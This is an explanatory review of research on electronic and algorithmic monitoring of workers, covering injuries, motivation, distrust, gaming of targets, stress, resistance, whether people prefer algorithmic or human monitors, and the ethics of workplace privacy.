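### When monitoring speeds up work

Monitoring can also make work more dangerous if employers use it to make people work faster. *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026), from the Inland Empire Labor and Community Center at the University of California, Riverside, cites an analysis of injury records which found that Amazon's warehouses had nearly twice the industry's average injury rate. Other research found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses, five years in a row.

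Luis, a former Amazon worker quoted in the brief, described how this pressure can lead to injury. He felt he couldn't take breaks when he needed them or ask colleagues to help him lift heavy items, because the company tracked his every move. He suffered physical pain and depression, and quit.

The injury rates alone don't prove that monitoring causes the injuries. Amazon might handle different goods from its competitors or record injuries more completely. Comparing Amazon's own warehouses avoids some of these problems, but robots can raise the pace by bringing items to workers faster, whether or not anyone times the workers.

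*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee under Senator Bernie Sanders, investigated the link between work speed and injuries. It described the most direct evidence, an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria that had connected a faster pace of work with more injuries. Amazon said that the report was factually wrong and that a second internal team had reviewed Project Soteria and found its conclusions invalid.

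California's AB 701, which took effect in 2022, requires employers to tell warehouse workers their quotas and bars quotas that stop them from taking breaks. It also protects the time workers spend following safety rules. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and said it doesn't use fixed quotas. The case was about whether Amazon had given workers written notice of their quotas, so it doesn't show that the quotas injured anyone.

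Research on algorithmic management in general gives the concern some support. *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 publications from 2022 to 2024 and, like the surveys on stress, found faster work and less autonomy. It also lists fatigue and accidents among the possible results, though it concentrates on psychological risks.

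These findings are compatible with the gains from coaching drivers, because the systems measure different things. A cab camera detects hazards, such as a phone in the driver's hand, and the driver can remove that hazard by putting the phone down. A warehouse scanner that times each item measures pace, and a worker may be able to keep up only by skipping a rest or lifting badly. The truck logs also measured a hazard, but drivers' pay still rewarded speed.

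An employer can easily end up using both kinds of system on the same person. Suppose a camera system prompts a packer to bend her knees, and each careful lift takes two seconds longer. If she lifts 200 boxes an hour, she loses almost seven minutes of that hour, which the scanner may record as slow work. She can lift carefully without being penalised only if the employer lowers her target to match.

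## How does monitoring change motivation and behaviour?

Monitoring can make people lose interest in their work, put in less effort for an employer who seems to distrust them, feel less responsible for what they do, or hide methods that work better than the official ones. It can also shift their effort towards whatever the system measures. None of these effects occurs everywhere, which may partly explain why the pooled studies found almost no average effect on performance.

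Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others. The strongest workplace experiment took place in a Chinese phone factory, the best-known test of distrust is a laboratory game, and most of the evidence on algorithmic management comes from surveys.

### Feedback that informs and feedback that controls

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic needs: autonomy (a sense of choosing their own actions), competence (a sense of being good at something) and relatedness (a connection with other people). Work that meets these needs supports intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake rather than to gain a reward or avoid a penalty.

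According to the theory, the same feedback can raise or lower motivation depending on how people take it. If they take it as information about how well they are doing, it can make them feel more competent. If they take it as pressure, they start to see the score as their reason for working. Suppose a call-centre worker listens to a recording in which she confused a customer. Going through it with a coach may make her want to explain things better next time. If the recording comes with a cut to her bonus, she may mostly want to avoid another cut.

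Researchers usually test intrinsic motivation by removing the reward or pressure and seeing whether people carry on. Hand washing dropped in the hospitals that stopped using hand-washing badges. This is a rough version of that test, and the result fits the theory but does not prove it.

Some evidence also supports the more hopeful prediction. *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* (Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulation study by Sailer and colleagues as a sign that parts of algorithmic management can motivate people. The study's performance graphs, badges and leaderboards made people feel more competent, but not freer to make decisions. Nobody's job depended on the leaderboard, so warehouse workers might feel very differently about the same display.

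Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, an overview of the research, describes a company that had grounds to dismiss a programmer who kept missing deadlines. Its monitoring data showed that he worked mostly alone and rarely asked for help, so the company trained him instead of dismissing him, and his performance improved dramatically. One case can't show how often monitoring helps in this way, and a manager might have learned the same thing by talking to him. The overview also links surveillance to lower creativity and poorer problem solving, which would harm a design studio more than a packing line.

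In the pooled studies, monitoring with feedback was associated with lower job satisfaction and more stress than monitoring without it, which fits poorly with the theory. Supporters of the theory can reply that most feedback at work feels controlling. That may be true, but researchers then need to ask workers how the feedback feels before they look at its effects, because otherwise the theory could explain any result.

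### When control looks like distrust

Agency theory treats control as a way to get more effort out of people. But a worker may also read it as a sign of what the employer thinks of her. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game between a principal and an agent.

The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. Each point the agent gives up is worth two points to the principal. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave the decision free or set a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so the principal should always set a minimum.

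Most agents didn't behave that way. Each of them stated what they would give in both cases:

| Minimum the principal could set | Average gift with the minimum | Average gift when free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

A principal who imposed a 10-point minimum would earn 35 points on average, compared with 46 for one who trusted the agent and set no minimum. The minimum forced selfish agents to give something, but many others gave less than they would have given freely. Most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. With a 20-point minimum, the loss almost disappeared because selfish agents had to give much more. Weak control therefore did worst, because it offended agents who were willing to give and got little from the rest.

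The game isolates the message that control sends, which is both its strength and the main reason to be careful with it. Setting a minimum isn't the same as monitoring, and the players were strangers with no wages, contract or future together. When Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions with 476 people in 2012, they again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to make control a bad choice.

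The agents' motive is also in dispute. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini compared control by the principal with control by a third party. Agents worked harder when the principal chose not to control them than when the third party made that choice. The researchers conclude that agents reward trust but don't punish distrust. If that is right, an employer who installs cameras loses some goodwill but shouldn't expect workers to retaliate. The loss may be small in an industry where every employer has cameras.

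Outside the laboratory, workers respond to monitoring in different ways. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports on a field experiment with 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who solicited donations for a nonprofit organisation. When the company seemed to be checking less, a significant share of callers cheated more, as agency theory predicts. But many others behaved the same however closely the company checked. Employees' opinions of how the company treated them helped explain the difference. An employer that designs its monitoring for the first group may alienate employees who don't need to be monitored.

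### Why monitored people may feel less responsible

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, found that monitoring can encourage the rule-breaking it is meant to discourage. Their explanation is that most people follow rules because of their own standards. Once an employer starts watching, people may come to feel that good conduct is the employer's responsibility, so their own standards restrain them less.

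The team first surveyed about 100 employees in the United States. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report behaviour such as stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly. Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022) explains that this showed only a correlation.

So the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. They also felt less responsible for their actions, which the researchers believe is why they cheated more. The team summarises the experiment in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, reposted by EQ Consultants.

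This seems to contradict the finding from the American restaurants, where waiters stole less after theft-monitoring software arrived. Both results make sense if monitoring weakens workers' conscience but also raises their risk of getting caught. Restaurant Guard named individual waiters, so the risk was obvious. Thiel, quoted on Atlassian's company blog, says the missing "moral compass" matters when people can get away with breaking rules. Monitoring should then reduce the offences it reliably detects and may increase the ones it misses. For example, a camera over the till might stop theft from the till but leave theft from the stockroom unchanged, or even increase it.

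Employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly were less likely to lose their sense of agency under monitoring. Thiel adds that it helped if the fair treatment came before the monitoring or along with it. That makes sense, since a worker who trusts her manager has less reason to see a camera as an insult. But people risk little by cheating in a short experiment, and nobody knows whether the effect would last for years in a real job.

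Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, offer independent support. They hired people for online gig work in which the researchers could observe misconduct directly. Telling workers about the organisation's values, through a code of ethics or a statement about social responsibility, reduced misconduct. Telling them about monitoring as well largely cancelled that benefit, so an employer that announces both together may gain little from its code of ethics.

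### A curtain around the production line

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a factory in southern China that made up to two million mobile devices a week. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, and hat colours showed everyone's role. For a month, three students worked on the lines as ordinary recruits, and only three managers knew who they were.

Experienced workers left the suggestion boxes empty but soon taught the students "a ton of little tricks" and told them not to use these in front of managers. One worker applied bar codes with one hand, which a student judged at least four times faster than the official method. When a manager came near, workers went back to the official procedure, so the lines slowed down during checks.

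The workers told the students that managers would blame any problem on the unofficial method, and that explaining an improvement took more effort than it was worth. They weren't hiding laziness, and because they got a flat wage per shift, the tricks earned them nothing extra. A training coordinator who had worked her way up from the line said workers didn't have "the kind of data they want".

Bernstein then returned to run an experiment, prompted by a worker's joke that her line would be much more productive behind curtains. He randomly picked two of 16 production lines, each with a day and a night shift, and the factory hung curtains around them for five months. Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. The curtains raised output by about 7% to 12%, depending on the statistical model.

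Novelty doesn't seem to explain the gain. The night shift believed the curtains were there for the day shift, yet its output rose more. Workers credited the gain about equally to being able to fix small problems on the spot, try out new ideas, and work with fewer interruptions. They learned neighbouring jobs so they could help at bottlenecks. On one line, they copied down English error messages they couldn't read and got an engineer to translate them, so they no longer had to stop and wait for help.

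The curtain hid the workers' methods, but the factory still counted every device electronically and engineers still came when a line went down, so the experiment is not a case against monitoring in general. The curtain also gave privacy to a group, whose members could still see one another. The experiment covered only two physical lines in one factory. Managers could detect from the output figures a shortcut that damaged the product, but not one that might eventually injure somebody, which is a good reason not to use curtains in a workplace such as a chemical plant.

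The result matters for computer vision because a camera can track how people work far more closely than a passing manager can. If the software's list of actions contains only the official way to apply a bar code, it will record the faster way as a deviation. Workers who know this will probably stick to the slower official way.

### Doing what the system counts

The factory also shows how a target can make managers' information unreliable. Each line had a whiteboard comparing hourly output with its goal. One student noticed that the figures were always perfect. The worker who filled in the board wrote 240 every hour without checking the real count on the computer, because managers came to complain about any hour that fell short. The line met its target by the end of the day, so he saw no harm. But managers couldn't use the board to find out when problems arose.

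Behind the curtain, the same kind of workers put the real count on computer screens around the line and asked the engineers for a larger monitor. So they wanted to know how they were doing and didn't object to measurement itself, but the whiteboard had mainly given other people a reason to interrupt them.

Workers can also hit a target honestly and still do worse work. In a hypothetical example, a call-centre worker spends 480 minutes a day on calls. A careful call takes eight minutes and solves 90% of problems, while a hurried one takes six and solves 60%. Hurrying raises the number of calls from 60 to 80 a day but lowers the number of problems solved from 54 to 48.

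| | Careful calls | Hurried calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 60 | 80 |
| Problems solved | 54 | 48 |
| Problems left unsolved | 6 | 32 |

If the employer counts calls, the hurried worker looks a third more productive, although she solves six fewer problems. Many of the 32 unhappy customers will call again, and each repeat call will add to some worker's count. Counting solved problems instead would help, but it would give workers a reason to avoid difficult customers.

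Monitored people may deliberately neglect what nobody counts. The best real tests of this come from truck drivers, some of whom apparently drove less safely once logs recorded their hours, and from people who did more but worse work for an AI evaluator. Both results fit this explanation, but the researchers can't be certain that the neglect was deliberate.

### More pressure and less discretion

Occupational psychologists often explain stress with the job demands-resources model. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as time pressure. Resources are the parts that help people cope or meet their basic needs, such as discretion, useful feedback and support from colleagues. Strain becomes likely when demands exceed resources. Monitoring can increase demands and reduce resources if it speeds up the work and leaves people fewer decisions about how to do it.

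Röttgen and Herbig's team expect algorithmic management to have mixed effects because software can remove annoyances as well as freedom. A courier whose app chooses the route, for example, no longer has to search for addresses, but she also can't visit the difficult customer first, while she is fresh. If the app then sets a deadline that doesn't allow time for stairs, she has a new problem and less freedom to solve it. Röttgen and colleagues conclude that, overall, algorithmic management probably raises the risk to mental well-being, but their paper is theoretical and tests none of these claims.

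Most of the evidence links algorithmic management to harm for workers. In *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues build on Martín and colleagues' review and note that workers also have less time for one another. They cite a survey of 27,250 EU workers in which each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management went with 21% more psychosocial risks and 16.5% more health problems. In another survey, of 5,141 Nordic workers, stress was nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in those that didn't use it.

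These numbers are less definite than they sound, because a "unit" of algorithmic management has no obvious meaning outside the survey and both surveys show only correlations. The editorial also reports that involving workers in decisions about the software limits the harm more than transparency alone. Evidence of benefits, such as flexible hours, is still limited and largely theoretical.

*Synthesizing the Ambivalent Effects of Algorithmic Management on Workers' Well-Being* (Abramova and Voronin, 2025) reviews research on online labour platforms such as Uber and Upwork, covering workers' income, social life and sense of purpose as well as their physical and mental health. "Ambivalent" seems the right word for a driver who likes choosing her hours but hates the rating system. An employee with fixed shifts may be rated in the same way without being able to choose her hours.

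Being watched can also be a demand in itself. In two experiments with 75 and 139 business students, *Observer Effects without Demand Characteristics* found that students under video monitoring got less done on a simple physical task than those the researchers left alone. Random assignment makes this good evidence of cause and effect. But the students had no time to get used to the camera, and a packer who has worked under a camera for years may hardly notice it.

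### How workers resist

Some workers who dislike monitoring put up with it, while others complain, withdraw effort, avoid observation, go to their union or quit. Johnathan Williams, who manages a Love's store in Wyoming and is monitored himself, told Cowboy State Daily that heavy-handed monitoring provokes passive-aggressive behaviour that can be hard to catch. He also values the cameras because they can prove he was at work when the time clock fails to record him.

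Resistance can lead to still more monitoring. Anteby and Chan, whose research Ethical Systems summarises, describe a cycle in which workers who dislike surveillance try to stay out of view, and managers take this as proof that more surveillance is needed. Each side may be right about what the other is doing, but an employer can easily miss its own part in the cycle if its data show only that workers have become harder to observe.

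Open protest works better when workers have a union or public attention. The Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, put heat and motion sensors under journalists' desks to detect whether anyone was sitting there. The newspaper at first presented them as an environmental measure. Journalists objected to the intrusion and pointed out that they often do their most important work away from their desks. The newspaper removed the sensors under pressure from staff, their union and the public.

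An individual worker has less protection. At Intermex, an American money-transfer company, an employee asked her manager to stop an app from tracking her location outside working hours. He refused and boasted that he could see how fast she was driving. She removed the app and lost her job. She then sued, and the company settled.

### When monitoring should harm morale

Judging by these mechanisms, a van camera that only beeps at the driver should do little harm. Her boss learns nothing from it, so she has little reason to see it as a sign of distrust, and she remains responsible for driving well. Every mechanism is likely to cause trouble if the clips go to a manager who cuts her bonus, nobody has explained the scoring, and the software counts mirror checks as distraction. For example, she would score better by checking her mirrors less.

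Most jobs fall somewhere in between, and the effects of monitoring depend on the details of the work. Where workers know the job better than their managers do, as in the phone factory, monitoring their results should do less damage than monitoring their methods. Where a wrong method can kill someone, the employer has a stronger reason to monitor how people work, and workers will probably cooperate more if they have helped decide what counts as a mistake. Individual penalties are easiest to defend for clear offences that the software detects reliably. They should do the most harm when workers can't control the number they are judged on, as with the packer waiting for a conveyor belt.

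The benefits of openness in earlier studies fit these predictions fairly well, but explaining a monitoring system won't always fix it. An explanation may stop a packer from suspecting that the employer distrusts them without reducing an excessive number of boxes to pack.

The mechanisms also lead to different predictions about monitoring that the law requires. If drivers mainly resent being distrusted, they should mind a compulsory logging device less than a camera their boss chose to install. If they mainly suffer from pressure and lost discretion, it shouldn't matter who ordered the device. Researchers could test this by asking drivers in the same firm about both devices, before and after the firm installs each one.

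## Do people mind being watched by an algorithm more than by a person?

Experimental results conflict. In one set of experiments, people felt less free, complained more and had fewer ideas when they thought an AI was watching them instead of a person. In another, most people preferred the algorithm, largely because they didn't want a person to judge them. The usual explanation is that people prefer algorithms for feedback and humans for evaluation, but this fits only part of the evidence.

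### Experiments in which people resisted the algorithm

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four studies. In the first, 107 Americans described a time when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They rated their autonomy lower under the AI (2.81 versus 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 7) and felt a stronger wish to resist it, for example by gaming or avoiding it (3.54 versus 2.93).

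Psychologists often report such differences as an effect size called d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here d was −0.32 for autonomy and 0.31 for resistance. But if a study compared an automated exam monitor with a kind supervisor, the difference could come from the situation rather than from who or what was watching.

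The second study avoided this problem by assigning 157 students at random. They worked in groups on a video call to think up themes for a theme park. Some met a research assistant who would check on them, while the others saw an "AI Technology Feed" in the call, which was actually an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park.

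Students who believed an AI was watching them came up with 6.07 attractions on average, while the others came up with 8.37 (d = −0.52). When the researchers asked for comments on the study, 30.9% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the other group. One student complained that people were "just trying to think of ideas and the AI monitor went off".

The research assistant had left the call between visits and delivered the message aloud, while the "AI" had stayed on the call throughout and sent the message in writing. In the third study, with 117 people, both stayed on the call and sent the message in writing. The AI group still came up with fewer ideas (6.18 versus 7.74, d = −0.43) and felt less autonomous (3.91 versus 4.61, d = −0.70). Seven of the 60 people in the AI group criticised the monitoring, while nobody in the other group did.

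Lower autonomy statistically explained the extra criticism but not the drop in ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest people may have had fewer ideas because the AI made them uneasy or broke their concentration. If so, giving workers back some sense of choice might not restore the lost output.

The main explanation proposed is that people expect an algorithm to ignore context, and that they overestimate how well other humans understand them. People who fear that software will misread them may restrict what they do, whether or not it makes more mistakes than a supervisor. A student who took exams under automated monitoring said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now".

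### Experiments in which people preferred the algorithm

In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) ran five experiments with 3,499 people in total. Each compared tracking where only an algorithm analysed the data with tracking where a person did. All ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7.

| People | Situation | What they rated | Algorithm | Person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
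| 117 undergraduates | App that tracks them during a test | Willingness to use it | 5.10 | 3.81 | 0.64 |
| 215 MBA students | Two job offers with tracking badges | Likelihood of accepting | 3.54 | 2.66 | 0.54 |
| 1,101 employed US adults | Smart badge at a retail firm | Acceptance of the badge | 3.10 | 2.70 | 0.22 |
| 1,063 US adults | Smart badge at a consulting firm | Expected intrinsic motivation | 4.91 | 4.64 | 0.18 |
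| 1,003 US adults | Optional smartwatch in a call centre | Willingness to use it | 3.81 | 3.30 | 0.27 |

The last three effect sizes are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The first two aren't strictly comparable because each person rated both versions, so d measures the gap against a different kind of spread. If calculated like the others, the undergraduates' d would be about 1.1 and the MBA students' would hardly change.

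The undergraduates believed their choice was real because they were due to take a test using the app later that week. Although both versions were said to raise scores by 65%, 79.4% of the students chose the algorithm.

The MBA students compared two jobs with the same pay. Both employers used badges that recorded time at the desk, face-to-face contact and how much each person spoke in meetings. The students expected to worry less about other people's opinions if an algorithm handled the data than if a person did (3.95 versus 4.70), and to feel more autonomous (2.71 versus 2.29). Schlund and Zitek found the opposite for autonomy. Raveendhran and Fast argue that fear of judgement makes people feel controlled, and that people fear judgement less from an algorithm because they don't think it forms opinions about them.

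Besides fear of judgement, another reason was that people in the call-centre experiment expected the algorithm's feedback to be more trustworthy and objective than a person's (4.56 versus 4.20). Online workers in *OK Computer* likewise thought human recruiters more prone to error than an algorithm given the same information, although that study concerned hiring, not monitoring.

People may prefer being monitored by an algorithm rather than a person and still not like it. Most of the acceptance ratings were below 4, the midpoint of the scale. In the consulting-firm experiment, 82% of people liked the situation at a company that didn't monitor its staff, compared with 47% when an algorithm tracked staff and about 41% when a person did. Introducing monitoring could therefore make a workplace less attractive even if the employer chooses the algorithm.

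### Does the purpose explain the difference?

Schlund and Zitek's first three studies involved evaluation, while the trackers in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments sent feedback to the person they tracked. This difference in purpose may explain the conflicting results. Someone who uses a smartwatch for her own fitness can ignore its failure to count a bicycle ride, but if her insurance discount depends on the count, she can't ignore the error and may start walking instead.

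Both teams tested whether the purpose of the monitoring mattered. In Schlund and Zitek's fourth study, 814 people imagined selling products by telephone. An algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them developmental feedback. In the retail-firm experiment, Raveendhran and Fast told people either that the badge data would serve only their personal development or that the company would use it for business and personnel decisions.

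| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy in the sales job | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Autonomy in the sales job | Feedback | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Acceptance of the badge | Company decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Acceptance of the badge | Feedback | 3.28 | 2.81 |

The sales study supports half of the proposed explanation. It shows that feedback can make an algorithm about as acceptable as a person, but not that people prefer the algorithm. People felt less autonomous when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did (d = −0.30). With feedback, they felt slightly more autonomous under the algorithm, but that difference could easily be chance (d = 0.13). Intentions to quit followed the same pattern less clearly. Under evaluation, they were 5.20 for the algorithm and 4.92 for the person, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical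 significance (p = 0.07).

The badge experiment fits this explanation less well. If people wanted humans to evaluate them, the person should have done better than the algorithm when the company used the data for decisions, but the algorithm still did better. Its lead was somewhat smaller than when the data was used for feedback, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

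The explanation might still be right if people didn't fully believe the badge scenario. They read that no human would view the data but that the company would base personnel decisions on it, so some may have doubted that anyone would judge them. The two studies also asked different questions, and a worker can accept a badge and still feel controlled by it. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask the same people both questions about the same job.

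The Dutch survey in *Let Me Check on You* also gives reason to doubt that a benign purpose is enough to make people accept AI monitoring. The system it described was meant to protect workers from accidents, but AI monitoring still lowered expected job satisfaction by about 0.15 standard deviations and perceived respect for workers' dignity and privacy by about 0.4. People thought the AI was about as effective as human supervisors, so doubts about whether it worked can't explain their dislike.

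Both experiments show that people prefer feedback to evaluation, whether a person or an algorithm is watching. In the sales study, using the algorithm for feedback instead of evaluation raised autonomy by 0.69 points, while having a person do the evaluation instead of the algorithm raised it by 0.36. An employer may therefore gain more by changing how it uses the results than by changing who analyses the calls.

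The feedback has to be genuine, though. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer calls monitoring developmental and then uses it to evaluate people. They also note that some tools, such as facial recognition meant to catch misconduct, would be hard to present as developmental. For monitoring in general, Zitek advised employers to make it more developmental or "ensure that people can add contextualization", according to Cornell University's *Study: More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees* (2024).

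### The fear of being judged and the fear of being misread

The kind of human watcher may also matter. In Raveendhran and Fast's badge experiments, the watcher was an analyst who studied a worker's conversations and tone of voice. In Schlund and Zitek's studies, it was a research assistant who monitored a short task, or someone who reviewed a sample of sales calls. Many people would find the analyst more intrusive than the call reviewer, so an algorithm could look better when compared with the analyst.

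The call-centre experiment only partly tests this idea. Raveendhran and Fast varied whether the smartwatch tracked job performance or health, and people preferred the algorithm by about the same margin in both cases. But even the job-performance version tracked tone of voice, so neither version resembled ordinary supervision, where a supervisor listens to a few calls.

van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, studied lost context among people who actually work under algorithms. They surveyed 435 European online crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. These views in turn helped explain whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

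Trust and the sense of fairness fell more among workers who felt that the system took their behaviour out of context, which supports Schlund and Zitek's account. But surveillance was less strongly linked to privacy concerns among these workers, perhaps because monitoring that misses people's circumstances also seems to reveal less about them. If so, adding context to make scores fairer could make the monitoring feel more intrusive.

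The survey followed people over time, so it is better evidence than a one-time questionnaire, but it can't prove that surveillance caused the distrust. It also didn't compare algorithms with human supervisors. Crowdworkers might be just as distrustful of a human who rejected their work without explanation.

### What happens when people do paid work

Experiments with real tasks and money give more mixed results than either set of scenarios. In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 pictures, for either ChatGPT or a graduate student to evaluate. Captions for ChatGPT averaged 251 characters, compared with 229 for the student, but at equal length they were worse by 0.12 to 0.2 standard deviations. Workers also pasted text into 20.1% of the captions they wrote for ChatGPT, about twice the share for the student.

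People produced more for the AI here, whereas Schlund and Zitek's students produced less. An important difference is that the students' "AI" interrupted them to say they weren't doing enough, while ChatGPT only judged the captions afterwards.

Almog and colleagues gave both groups the same number of bonuses, so the results can't be explained by people expecting one judge to be more lenient. They also asked people how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. Happiness averaged 4.41 out of 5 with a human judge and 4.09 with ChatGPT. A person's opinion may therefore be both more frightening and more rewarding. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that highly competent employees might accept human tracking more readily because they want someone to notice their work.

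Employers have a strong financial reason to choose the AI anyway. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students charged $6,480 for the same job and took an average of 54 hours each. For routine captions, an employer might reasonably accept slightly lower quality at that price.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, in which workers had either an AI or a human manager. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to work there again. Yet in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. People's views of a hypothetical AI manager may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave under a real one.

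Most of the evidence on both sides is limited because participants did not stand to lose a job. Raveendhran and Fast's last three experiments and Schlund and Zitek's fourth study used online participants and imagined jobs, while the experiments with live monitoring mostly used students and lasted minutes. According to *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), imagined scenarios rarely recreate the pressure of real-time evaluation, and single tasks miss the effects of repeated feedback.

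Attitudes may also have changed since the main experiments. Schlund and Zitek ran theirs before ChatGPT and similar chatbots were public, and Raveendhran and Fast's are older still. The Dutch survey still found objections in late 2025, so greater familiarity with AI evidently hasn't removed them, at least in the Netherlands.

Many workers are watched by both an algorithm and a person. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes "double monitoring" in warehouses, where software tracks workers' productivity rates and managers watch their attitudes and work ethic. When the data show a gap, the manager can consider the reason or apply the number strictly. The warehouse workers saw their managers, not the software, as the unpredictable part of the system. A human in charge can supply context that an algorithm lacks, but workers can't count on that person to do so.

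## What is ethically at stake, and can a worker consent to it?

Employers have good moral reasons to monitor some kinds of work. But many objections to monitoring would remain even if the software never made a mistake or harmed anyone's health. These objections concern who decides what to record, what happens to the records later and whether workers can refuse. Workers can consent to monitoring, but only under conditions that many jobs don't meet, so a signed contract is weak evidence of consent.

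### The case for monitoring

A worker who accepts wages for eight hours has promised to work for them, and the employer may reasonably check that she does. The employer usually also owns the laptop, van or building she uses, and owners can normally set terms for the use of their property.

Many employers also owe duties to other people. A hospital has a duty to its patients to make sure staff clean their hands, and a bank has a duty to protect its customers from a clerk who might sell their details. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, argue that a main purpose of monitoring is to detect insider threats, meaning people with authorised access who damage or leak a company's assets, deliberately or by mistake. They cite a figure from DTEX that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. DTEX sells software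 to detect insider threats, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would give employers a reason to monitor.

Fairness may be the strongest argument for monitoring. A supervisor who relies on impressions may favour friends or let last week's mistake outweigh a good year. A record can protect a quiet worker who would otherwise be overlooked, and an employer who refuses to keep one leaves her dependent on what the supervisor remembers.

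Each of these arguments justifies only some monitoring. Paying for someone's time entitles an employer to check her work, but not everything she does or feels while working. Ownership has limits too, since a landlord can't film the tenant just because he owns the flat. The duty to protect customers justifies only monitoring that protects them, and Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive surveillance can produce so many alerts that real threats go unnoticed. Records are fairer than impressions only if they measure the work, and the packer who had to wait for parcels would have been judged more fairly by an observant supervisor.

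### Privacy as control, and privacy as fitting the setting

Suppose an employer's monitoring system always identified what workers were doing and why, and caused no stress or injury. Objections about false alerts, unfair scores and health would no longer apply, but most privacy objections would remain.

In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the legal scholar Alan Westin described privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The argument against monitoring is then that people have a right to control information about themselves, and monitoring wrongs them by taking that control away. Better software strengthens this objection, because a system that can interpret everything leaves workers with control over less information.

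But the first premise is too broad. A surgeon has no right to hide her error rate from the hospital, and a cashier can't forbid colleagues to notice that he is late. The premise is more plausible if it covers only information that the employer has no legitimate need for. The argument then needs a criterion for legitimate need.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. She calls this theory contextual integrity. Describing a flow means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A change in any of these can break a norm.

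For example, a nurse tells the hospital's occupational doctor about her back pain so that she can get lighter duties. If the doctor then tells a manager who is choosing whom to make redundant, the nurse would rightly feel betrayed, because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is still true and no outsider has stolen it. On the same theory, a foreman who counts packed boxes does nothing wrong, because everyone in a warehouse expects that.

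Norms can change, however, and some are bad. If every warehouse installs cameras, filming becomes normal, and anyone who judged by custom alone would have to approve of it. Nissenbaum therefore treats a broken norm as a sign that a practice may be wrong, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Under this test, a customary practice can still be wrong, but the test is less decisive than deferring to custom, because employers and workers may disagree about what a workplace is for.

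### A list of privacy harms

Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, thought that the search for a single definition of privacy had failed. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he instead listed 16 kinds of problem in four groups:

| Group | Problems | An example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Surveillance, interrogation | A camera films a nanny all day |
| Processing it | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | An employer matches "anonymous" video with badge records to find out who is in it |
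| Spreading it | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion | A manager posts a clip of a worker on social media |
| Invading someone's life | Intrusion, decisional interference | A live-in carer has a camera in her bedroom |

Exclusion means keeping people from knowing how others handle their data or having a say in it. Distortion means spreading false or misleading information about someone. It is the only one of the 16 that perfect accuracy would clearly prevent. Most of the others depend on what employers do with correct information.

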